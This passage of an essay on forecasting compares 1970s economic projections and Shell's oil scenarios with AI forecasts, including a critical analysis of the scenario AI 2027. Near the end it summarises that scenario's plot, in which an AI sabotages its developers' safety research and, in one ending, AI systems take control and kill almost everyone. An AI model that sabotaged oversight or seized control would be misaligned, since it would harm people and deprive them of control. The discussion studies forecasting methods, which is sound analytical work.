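Blinder and Rudd defend the supply-shock explanation. They attribute the first burst of inflation mainly to rising food prices, rising energy prices and the end of President Nixon's wage and price controls, which had been holding prices down. They point out that inflation fell quickly between 1974 and 1976, when these shocks were not repeated. Steadily excessive spending would not easily explain such a sharp fall.

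Even on Blinder and Rudd's figures, oil accounts for less than half of the first recession. They estimate that more expensive imported oil reduced what the US economy could produce by about 1.1 percent. It also acted like a tax paid to foreigners, because the cost of imported petroleum rose by $21.4 billion, or about 1.5 percent of GDP. If Americans cut their other spending by 90 percent of that, and the effects on other people's incomes increased the total loss by half, output would fall by a further 2 percent. The two effects add up to a little over 3 percent, but the actual loss was nearly 8 percent. Blinder and Rudd think other effects of the shock explain some of the gap. For example, uncertainty may have led firms and households to postpone large purchases.

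Barsky and Kilian argue that monetary policy could have produced stagflation without any supply shock. In the early 1970s the Bretton Woods system, which had tied the world's main currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, broke down. This left central banks freer to expand the money supply, and many did. In Barsky and Kilian's model, some firms don't notice that policy has changed and keep raising their prices at the previous rate of inflation. The share of such firms after *t* quarters is e^(−0.08*t*), so slightly more than half are still unaware after two years. The extra money therefore raises output first and prices later. Inflation keeps rising as more firms notice the change, even after output has begun to fall, which produces a period of stagflation.

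Their best evidence is about timing. Industrial commodity prices rose broadly before the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised the price of oil. US inflation was also higher in the 1969–70 recession (4.9 percent) than in the boom before it (2.6 percent), so mild stagflation had occurred before the embargo. Kilian (2009), in *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation*, adds that later oil shocks did not bring stagflation back, and attributes this to the absence of another large change in monetary policy. Blinder and Rudd reply that the economy has changed, so that oil price increases now affect other prices much less.

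The embargo was a political decision, but it also depended partly on economic trends. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira reviews the evidence in a collection edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*. An Arab embargo had failed in 1967, but the 1973 embargo was effective because years of fast growth in oil consumption had left little spare capacity elsewhere to replace Arab oil. Producing countries were also taking control of their oil from foreign companies, which gave them a reason to leave some of it in the ground and wait for higher prices.

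Both sides in this dispute agree that governments made serious mistakes in managing their economies. Blinder and Rudd accept that US productivity growth began to slow in the late 1960s, and that by the time of the embargo its trend was about a percentage point below the average of the previous twenty years. Policymakers didn't notice, so they overestimated how much the economy could produce and tolerated too much spending, which added to inflation. Kahn and Wiener's confidence in governments was therefore misplaced. Their projection also left out the embargo, but much of the damage probably came from the policy mistakes.

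### Other forecasters made similar mistakes

Officials in Western governments and state companies also underestimated the price of oil. According to Madureira's chapter in Bösch and Graf, they expected before the crisis that a barrel would cost between $3 and $4.50 in 1985. The average OPEC price after the two shocks was about $10, with both figures in 1971 prices. Influential experts had predicted that competition would push the price down in the long run. Madureira credits James Akins of the US State Department and the Shell scenario planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland with coming close to foreseeing the crisis.

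Forecasters who knew about the oil shocks then made a different mistake. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed dozens of projections of US energy use in 2000, many of them made after the shocks. Actual use was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the projected range. Almost every forecaster except the energy analyst Amory Lovins had considered such a low figure implausible. The others had failed to foresee how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to high prices. Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 were systematically too confident and underestimated the surprises that their models left out. They argue that a model can only be reliable over decades if the structure it describes stays the same, and that economies don't stay the same for that long.

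One common cause of such mistakes is what political scientist William Ascher called "assumption drag", forecasters' habit of keeping a core assumption after evidence has contradicted it. He used the term in *Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978), which examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. An energy forecaster who takes a growth rate from an old economic study, for example, will repeat that study's error however good the energy model is. *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions* (Light, 1985) lists assumption drag as one of four reasons why forecasts for the US public pension system went wrong, along with politics, technique, and changes in society and the economy.

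Kahn and Martel's 6 percent looks like a case of assumption drag, except that they were clearly paying attention to the evidence. Within about a year, they doubled their estimate of the probability of a depression. They changed their estimate of how likely the baseline was to fail much faster than they changed the baseline itself.

Forecasters made the same kind of error much more recently. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) studied why they missed the surge in US inflation in 2021, when the monthly figures averaged an annual rate of 6.93 percent. He fitted a simple statistical model, which predicts inflation from its own recent behaviour, to the full sample of past data, and it forecast about 3.5 percent. When he fitted the same model only to data from 1973 to 1980, most of the gap between the forecast and actual inflation disappeared. He also corrected the original forecast using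 the model's errors from 1978 and 1979, and got 6.83 percent.

The full sample of inflation data included the 1970s, but nearly four decades of mostly low and stable inflation outweighed them. Those decades seem to have had a similar effect on people's expectations. In February 2021, before inflation rose sharply, Americans over 60 typically expected inflation of 4 percent over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3 percent. Kahn and Wiener likewise knew about the Great Depression but gave more weight to the twenty good years after the war.

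Forecasters were not necessarily wrong to leave the 1970s out. A forecaster who relied on that decade during the 2010s would have wrongly predicted high inflation every year. Stevanović answers that there were signs by December 2020, including rising commodity prices, loose monetary policy and unprecedented pressure on supply chains. This is a reasonable defence, but he chose the comparison after seeing the result. To know how useful the method is, one would also have to count the times similar signs appeared and no surge followed.

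### How much of the failure was deliberate?

In Kahn's defense, he and Wiener excluded stagnation on purpose and told their readers so, and US output in 2000 fell well within their published range. The claim about raw materials also looked better in 2000 than in 1974, since energy use had stayed far below most forecasts and oil shocks were causing much less inflation. Kahn and Martel expected commodity shortages to end in a surplus when many people feared permanent scarcity, and oil prices did collapse in 1986.

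The exclusion of surprises doesn't explain all of the error, however. Kahn and Wiener chose a growth rate above the post-war average, which accounted for the largest part of their error for US output. They also misjudged how well governments understood the economy, and the projection relied on that judgement, so this mistake was not one of the excluded surprises. The range they gave is a weaker defence than it seems, because their best estimate was near the top of it.

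Leaving out shocks is easier to defend. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, writes that forecasters can rarely be sure they have thought of every possible surprise, and that even one they have thought of, such as a war, is hard to describe because it could be of almost any size. But Kahn and Wiener had thought of stagnation as a possible surprise.

An artificial baseline can be published with alternatives that assume different growth rates. The US Energy Information Administration's reference case assumes that current laws won't change, which is about as artificial as assuming no surprises. But the EIA also publishes cases with higher or lower economic growth and cases with higher or lower oil prices, and it regularly compares its old reference cases with what happened. Readers can see how a different growth rate would change the projection and how large the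 errors have usually been.

The 1970s are also a limited test of how a baseline handles new technology, because an oil embargo is a political and economic shock. Ministers can announce an embargo in a day, and it does damage by cutting off something the economy already depends on. People have to develop a new technology, build it and learn to use it, which may give forecasters more warning, but its effects can last far longer than an embargo's.

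In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission used optimistic cost estimates to project a growing market for nuclear power. Craig and colleagues report that the costs did not fall as predicted and that orders for new plants had vanished by the 1980s. Productivity growth, which depends partly on technology, also slowed during the 1970s. In both cases technology probably delivered less than projected, so the decade provides little evidence of how accurate a surprise-free projection would be if a technology suddenly delivered much more.

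## How did Shell use a surprise-free scenario before the oil shock?

Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell knew Kahn's method and wrote a surprise-free scenario in 1971. By 1973 they had decided it would not happen and made an oil supply disruption their baseline instead. Shell's experience is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with Kahn's approach, but the comparison is imperfect because Shell's planners had only one industry to think about, usually looked ahead fifteen years or less, and could revise their work every year.

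The best-known account is Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), an article in the Harvard Business Review. Wack, a French economist, led much of Shell's scenario work with his colleague Ted Newland. Both took part in a 1967 scenario exercise at the Hudson Institute, as the historian Jenny Andersson reports in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021).

### Four scenarios that nobody could use

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system for planning its operations, from the oil well to the petrol station, six years ahead. The system assumed steady growth. Oil projects take so long to build and pay off that six years was too short, so Shell also studied the year 2000 and asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead.

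These studies suggested that steady growth would end. Demand was rising so fast that the industry would soon have almost no spare capacity. The extra oil would have to come from the Middle East, where governments would probably not let production rise enough to supply it. The market had long been oversupplied, which favored buyers, but it was about to favor sellers. Wack writes that only something close to a lasting world depression could have kept demand low enough to prevent this shift.

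Shell's planners therefore already had reasons to doubt continuity when they wrote their first full set of scenarios in 1971:

- Scenario I was surprise-free, and the planners had "virtually lifted" it from the Unified Planning Machinery.
- In Scenario II, the producing countries tripled their tax on oil in 1975, when their price agreement with the oil companies, signed in Tehran, came up for renegotiation. Economic growth and oil demand then weakened.
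- In Scenario III, the world economy grew only half as fast as in Scenario I.
- In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power grew at the expense of oil.

Wack thought that a surprise-free scenario rarely comes true but that every set of scenarios needs one. Most managers already believed in something like it without having said so. If they found their own outlook among the scenarios, they could compare it with the others. A set of only strange futures would probably put them off the exercise. Kahn and Wiener also offered their projection as a norm for comparison, but Wack wanted the comparison to change his readers' minds.

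The four scenarios did not achieve this. Shell's top managers could see that the set was reasonable, but they had no idea what to do with it. They were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But when they chose where to drill, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways to spread the risk. With the scenarios, they knew only that demand might grow quickly or slowly, and they had no basis for judging which. Kahn and Wiener's eight canonical variations had much the same weakness.

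### What had already been decided?

Wack's solution was to separate predetermined elements from uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Wack warned that planners seldom have enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, so they have to be equally open about what remains uncertain.

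The 1971 scenarios helped Shell's planners find predetermined elements, because anything that happened in all four was a candidate. One example was the fall in Iran's ratio of reserves to production, which is the number of years its known oil would last at the current rate. In round numbers, a country with 60 billion barrels that pumps 1.5 billion a year has enough for 40 years. If it triples production without finding more, it has enough for about 13. The planners expected Iran to find more oil than it pumped until about 1975 and less after that. They concluded that Iran would then try to raise prices instead of production, and might even pump less. Wack wrote, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," and the conclusion did not depend on Iran being hostile to the West.

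Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but a different reason to hold back. The oil companies' plans implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn more than its government could usefully spend. Inflation would erode any surplus kept in the bank, so the government had reason to leave the oil in the ground. Higher prices would strengthen this incentive. A government that needs $10 billion a year has to sell 5 billion barrels at $2 each, but only 2 billion at $5. When the planners compared the main exporters, they found none with both the reserves to supply the oil that Scenario I required and enough use for the income to want to supply it.

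Some producers were already behaving this way. According to Madureira's chapter in Bösch and Graf, Libya cut its output from 3.7 million to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months in 1970. Kuwait froze production at 2 million barrels a day after a parliamentary dispute in 1972 over whether its reserves were much smaller than reported.

The analysis was wrong in some details. Iran did push for much higher prices in 1973, but it did not join the Arab production cuts. Madureira also thinks Shell's planners were wrong to doubt that the producers could spend their new income quickly, a doubt that was one of their reasons for expecting production limits. "Predetermined" was a strong word for their conclusion because governments, unlike floodwater, can change their plans. The planners were making a judgement about motives, though they had good figures to support it.

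### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners presented two new families of scenarios. In the A family, a disruption of the oil supply came in 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the B family, the world somehow had enough energy. The planners considered the A family much more likely. They wrote the B family mainly to show managers what would have to happen for their own expectations to come true.

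One of the B scenarios avoided a shortage through ten years of low economic growth, which the planners thought governments and voters would refuse to accept. In another, producers and consumers cooperated and the world muddled through. Wack admits that the planners couldn't rationally justify it, but they kept it because the worst does not always happen. In the remaining one, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, a very high supply of oil met rising demand.

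| Miracle | What had to happen | Why the planners doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Companies find enough oil in every region to meet demand in 1985, including 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada | Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance by itself, but all of them together only a very small chance |
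| Politics | Every major producer pumps as much as consumers want | Countries that could not spend the income would be exchanging oil for bank deposits that inflation eroded |
| No emergencies | The region has no wars, nature causes no disasters, and demand has no unexpected peaks | The industry would have no spare capacity to deal with any of these |

If there were four regions, each with an independent 30 percent chance of success, the exploration miracle would have a probability of 0.3 to the fourth power, or less than 1 percent. The chances were probably not independent, because better drilling technology would help everywhere. But even if all the regions succeeded or failed together, the probability would be only 30 percent, and the other two miracles would still have to happen. If each of the three miracles had an independent 30 percent chance, the probability of all three would be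 less than 3 percent.

This explains why Shell could drop continuity as its baseline. Each condition for continuity was unlikely, so the most likely path included a discontinuity. The earlier example differed because each of its ten hazards was unlikely.

The test is easy to abuse, because any future looks unlikely when divided into enough conditions. A disruption also depended on conditions, such as continued growth in demand and no huge discoveries outside the Middle East. A fair comparison would examine both futures in the same way. Shell's planners did some of this in 1973, when they looked for developments that could postpone the disruption. They found only two and ruled out both: a new oil region as large as the Middle East in a country that could spend the revenue, and consuming countries seizing oil fields.

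In 1985 Saudi Arabia produced less than 4 million barrels a day, about a sixth of what the three-miracles scenario required. The planners were right that the scenario's supply would not appear. The world did not need it, because high prices after two shocks had reduced demand for oil, and the Saudis had cut production to stop the price from falling.

### Making the disruption the baseline

By Wack's account, the planners decided in 1973 to make the disruption their surprise-free scenario. They were sure it was coming, though they did not know when, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. They assumed continuity in two "phantom" scenarios, which they regarded as illusions. One delayed the disruption by five years, the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and the other by fifteen, the time needed to pay for it. Managers could use these to estimate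 how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that came late.

Kahn and Martel raised their estimate of the odds of a depression but still left it out of their 1974 baseline. Shell's planners changed the baseline itself, and their new one contradicted what most people in the oil industry expected. This also changed the meaning of "surprise-free", since Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection had agreed with current expectations.

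Shell's planners had clearly shifted their scenarios towards a disruption before it happened, but they may have been less certain of it than Wack later remembered. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, goes through the internal scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He finds that the January 1973 book included three scenarios with a disruption before 1980, and that a May 1973 paper concentrated on a single threatening scenario. But that paper called the scenario "an extreme assumption", which is hard to reconcile with the planners having considered a disruption inevitable. Wack also says that the 1973 scenarios described the coming turbulence as "the rapids", while Jefferson finds that the label was introduced in October 1974, a year after the embargo.

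### What Shell foresaw and what it missed

The planners foresaw that power would pass to the producing countries and that prices would rise sharply, but they were much less accurate about how far. According to *The man who saw the future*, an admiring profile of Wack in strategy+business, they warned in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10 a barrel. The scenario books that Jefferson describes contain no such figure.

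| Estimate | Price per barrel |
|---|---|
| Shell study, January 1971 | At most $2.75 by 1975 |
| Highest Shell scenario, January 1973 | $6.15 |
| British government think tank, worst case, May 1973 | $9 |
| Official price of Saudi light crude, January 1974 | $11.65 |

The British estimate came from the Central Policy Review Staff, which advised Prime Minister Edward Heath. Its head, Victor Rothschild, had been Shell's research director. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, argues that Shell's scenarios clearly influenced the staff's report.

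Shell's dates were also wrong. Turnbull reports that in October 1971 Rothschild and Shell's David Barran warned Heath of a world energy crisis in ten to twenty-five years. The crisis came two years later. The 1972 scenarios moved the date to 1975, which was much closer.

None of the scenarios predicted the war that set off the embargo, but Egypt hid its preparations well enough to fool even Israeli intelligence. According to Madureira, Wack expected an oil crisis with or without a war. The three-miracles argument, in which the industry could not cope with a war once its spare capacity was gone, came closest to describing what happened. But because the war came first, nobody can know whether the producers would have caused a similar disruption in 1975 without one.

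Shell also missed much of the economic damage. Madureira finds that its scenarios overlooked the recession and inflation that followed, and Jefferson thought the growth and inflation forecasts still circulating at Shell in January 1974 were too optimistic. Shell anticipated developments in oil much better than Kahn did, but neither foresaw stagflation.

### Did the scenarios help Shell?

The popular story is that the scenarios made Shell rich. According to the strategy+business profile, Forbes magazine called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s, when its finances were relatively weak. Shell then became one of the industry's two leading companies, which the profile attributes partly to the scenarios.

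The evidence for this is weak. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after they saw them. For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario programme. Wilkinson and Kupers had both worked at Shell, one of them as a scenario planner, so they had little reason to belittle the programme, but they found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. BP also warned the British government of a crisis. And Shell discovered the Brent field in the North Sea, one of its great successes of the period, in 1971, before it wrote the scenarios credited with changing its thinking.

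Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the method from American nuclear planning to business. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, but Turnbull thinks Wack's papers show some influence. One of the better-documented effects was an expensive mistake, Shell's purchase of half of a nuclear reactor company, General Atomic, in 1973. According to Jefferson, Shell bought it because it expected higher oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

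Andersson questions whether foresight was the main purpose of Shell's scenarios. Drawing on Wack's papers, she argues that Shell used them to answer the OPEC governments and the Club of Rome, which published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. Both had described oil as a limited resource. In her reading, the scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of free markets and multinational companies with a chaotic world of state control, and were meant to persuade governments and the public, as well as Shell's managers, that the big oil companies still had a useful role.

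Wack himself says that Shell used the 1972 scenarios to warn governments, so Andersson is surely right that persuasion mattered. This is a good reason to distrust how the scenarios portray government intervention, but a weaker reason to doubt the argument about miracles, which anyone could check against figures for reserves and demand.

### Why the method suited oil

Shell's planners could quantify most of what they needed to know. They had estimates of each country's reserves, production and income, and they knew how fast demand was growing and how long it took to build a refinery or open a coal mine. Since every barrel consumed had to come from some source, they could use these figures to check whether known sources would meet demand. If supply fell short, either demand had to fall or something else had to change.

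To use the method on a new technology, a planner would need similar figures for the resources its progress depends on, such as money, materials, electricity and skilled people. These would include how quickly the supply of each could grow and whether the people who controlled it wanted to supply more. The hardest figure to find would be how much progress each additional unit produces. While an extra barrel of oil always replaces a missing one, doubling the number of researchers may double the rate of discovery or barely change it.

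Shell's record with new technologies was mixed. It could count barrels of oil, but it could not reliably estimate the cost of a type of reactor that nobody had built commercially, and its bet on that reactor failed. It did better with solar power. Jefferson reports that Shell's planners predicted in 1977 that solar power would not have a major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century, which was right. They also suggested that its cost might fall by 90 percent between 1985 and 2000, but the price of solar panels fell by only about half.

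## How did an intelligence explosion become the central case in AI scenarios?

In 1965, two years before *The Year 2000* appeared, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

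Good's argument doesn't show that anyone can build the first such machine, though according to SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would do so in the twentieth century. The argument also doesn't show how fast an intelligence explosion would be, because a machine that can design a better one might need decades to do it.

Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence first in a table of 25 possibilities that were important but less likely than their hundred very likely innovations. They called the 25 possibilities "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a probability between about 17 and 83 percent.

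Good could have accepted that range, so he may not have disagreed much with Kahn and Wiener about the odds. But Kahn and Wiener didn't think a development with even odds belonged among those to expect. This is reasonable for any one item, but if all 25 had even odds, about a dozen should have come true, and a baseline that left them all out would greatly understate the change to expect.

Kahn and Wiener also knew how fast computers were improving. They measured performance by dividing the size of a computer's memory by the time it took to add two numbers, and found that it had grown tenfold every two or three years for fifteen years. They wrote that if this continued until 2000, performance would rise by a factor of between a hundred billion and ten quadrillion, and people would have to reconsider every current idea about what computers couldn't do. They thought computers would probably match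 or surpass some of the most humanlike intellectual abilities by then. The trend pointed towards something like true AI, but they did not include true AI in their central case.

### From a possibility to a default

By 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made superhuman intelligence his default. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", he expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His main reasons were the steady improvement of computer hardware and the advantage that each advance in automation would give to whoever made it, which would make the process very hard to stop. Kahn and Wiener had treated true AI as the departure that needed explaining, whereas Vinge asked what signs to expect if superhuman intelligence were not coming, such as hardware progress levelling off. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*,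 he described a future without it as "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which resembles Kahn's standard world seen in an unflattering light.

Vinge gave a range of dates but no year-by-year account of how the world would get there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, tried to write one in "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened as he described. He assumed by default that companies would keep building larger language models and finding more uses for them. The story contains no intelligence explosion, but it ends three years before 2029, his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people. He had intended to continue the story to AGI and beyond, so the post looks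 like a continuity scenario mainly because of where it ends.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, included the explosion in "Situational Awareness" (2024), a series of essays. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, for a combined improvement of roughly tenfold a year. He concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and said this required only believing in straight lines on a graph. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers, which might make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

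Aschenbrenner relied on existing trends until AI could do research, and on a version of Good's argument after that. This made the explosion much easier to defend as a baseline, because a reader who accepted the trends had already accepted most of the steps leading to it. Kahn and Wiener had included a postindustrial society in their surprise-free projection for a similar reason.

### How five people wrote *AI 2027*

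In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research and founded an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who made the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

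Their method resembled that of "What 2026 Looks Like". They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period in turn until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and other actors and decide what to do as events unfold. More than 100 people gave them comments. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending.

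They published numerical forecasts with the story, but the story was only partly based on them. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the team had made the computing forecasts early and copied them into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. These later forecasts affected the spacing of some milestones but mostly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

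Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when he and his coauthors started the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024. It had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but they kept the story in 2027. Kahn and Martel had done something similar in 1974, when they raised the odds of a depression but kept their 6 percent growth rate. A long, detailed baseline seems especially likely to stay fixed after forecasts change, since changing one date means rewriting everything that depends on it.

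### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. This part of their baseline is close to a surprise-free projection for someone who knows the field. In the story's 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research so much that they bend the lines upwards.

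Their forecast of automated coding relied partly on work by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR measured the coding tasks AI could complete by how long they would take a skilled person. This length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person years.

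| Date in the story | What AI can do | Algorithmic progress, compared with humans working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Do all the coding of the best human engineers, faster and more cheaply | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research at OpenBrain | 10 times |
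| August 2027 | Do all the intellectual work of AI research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Surpass every human at AI research, even at human speed | 50 times |

AI becomes vastly better than the best human researcher in November 2027 and much better than the best human at every intellectual task in December.

The team dated each milestone by estimating how long humans alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to allow for help from AI. For example, if humans would need five years for a step and AI made research fifteen times as fast, the step would take four months.

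The team assumed that adding labour speeds up research less than proportionally. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because the company lacks the computing power to test all its ideas and extra coding helps less and less. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the shortage of computing power is a real constraint. He still thinks that many small improvements in how researchers use their computers would compound into a rapid takeoff, and bases this partly on the team's survey of AI researchers. Most of those researchers expected AI help to make their work only somewhat faster, which is weak support for a 50-fold speedup.

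The politics centers on a race with China, which steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest AI is sabotaging their work, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going, and AI systems with goals of their own take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans keep control.

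The team first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible. They added the other partly to show what success might involve, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. Lifland said they had tried to write a hopeful ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the politics realistic. That difficulty may reflect real politics, but it may also follow from the setup, in which China is only about two months behind when the committee votes.

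### Why write one concrete path?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought claims about the future of AI were often too vague to check. They compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, which they considered impossible to do accurately but still worth trying. Filling in details made them notice connections they had missed and would let people judge later who had been right. Lifland added that a concrete story gives critics something specific to disagree with and reaches people who wouldn't read an abstract argument. Kahn and Wiener had also offered their projection as a baseline for others to disagree with, but *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers almost month by month.

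However, a story built from the most likely event at each step would be too uneventful. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chose the most likely course would never include such an event. But the chance of at least one in the thirty-three months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 is about 63 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier thirty-three-year example. The team therefore tried to include some strange events, though Lifland thinks they probably included too few.

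Including them makes the whole scenario less likely, because each particular event is improbable even if something like it is likely. For example, the team had to choose what goals the AI would develop, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also put the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans below 50 percent, though he said many of his coauthors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an explosion by the end of 2027, a 15 percent chance of those goals, and a 50 percent chance of extinction given both. The whole sequence then has a probability of 1.5 percent, but the chance of an explosion is still 20 percent, because most of the plot is irrelevant to that estimate.

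### Was 2027 the mode or the median?

The team's modal forecast was 2027, but Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but evidently recorded some months earlier, Lifland said that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

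The team described the pace of progress during 2027 as roughly their median guess, and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The story therefore combines a modal starting date for the explosion with a roughly median speed. If getting from automated coding to superintelligence took five times as long as the story's nine months, superintelligence would arrive in late 2030, even if coding were automated on schedule.

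Many readers missed the distinction between the mode, or most likely year, and the median. When Kokotajlo's median later moved to around 2030, several newspapers reported that he had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027 and that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. Comparing 2027 with 2030 suggests that Kokotajlo's forecast slipped by three years, but his median had moved by about two. The group had also added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

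This reply is right about the comparison, but the group was partly responsible for the confusion. It put the modal year in the title and did not report its medians prominently, as it acknowledged. Lifland said the title had led people to focus on the date more than the team anticipated. The foreword also calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", so readers were right to treat it as a prediction, though they misjudged how confident the group was in it.

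Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely, but it often makes it more believable. Critics of Kahn's surprise-free case had already worried that readers would take it for a forecast. The risk is greater with *AI 2027*, since a reader is more likely to remember a stolen AI model and a committee vote than a table of economic growth rates. Lifland thinks scenarios have the advantage of making a danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. But it is hard to do this without also making one particular version of the danger seem too likely.

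### The forecasts through 2026

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI moved a long way, both earlier and later. The April 2026 entries are the January figures adjusted by the group's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
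| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland said he discounted forecasts of early AGI in 2021 because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. He later changed his mind because progress was faster than he had expected, but he attributes one revision, in mid-2024, at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Such social influence is much weaker evidence than a test result, and it is a reason not to count the agreement of a few colleagues as several independent forecasts.

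AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The medians moved slightly earlier again in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

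The group also clarified whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate efforts to slow AI down. Some members had been assuming there would be none, while the group's published material implied that the forecasts allowed for them. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasts would now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them easier to interpret, but also makes them conditional, like Kahn and Martel's growth forecast, which assumed no depression. To work out when AGI will actually arrive, a reader also has to estimate how likely governments or companies are to intervene.

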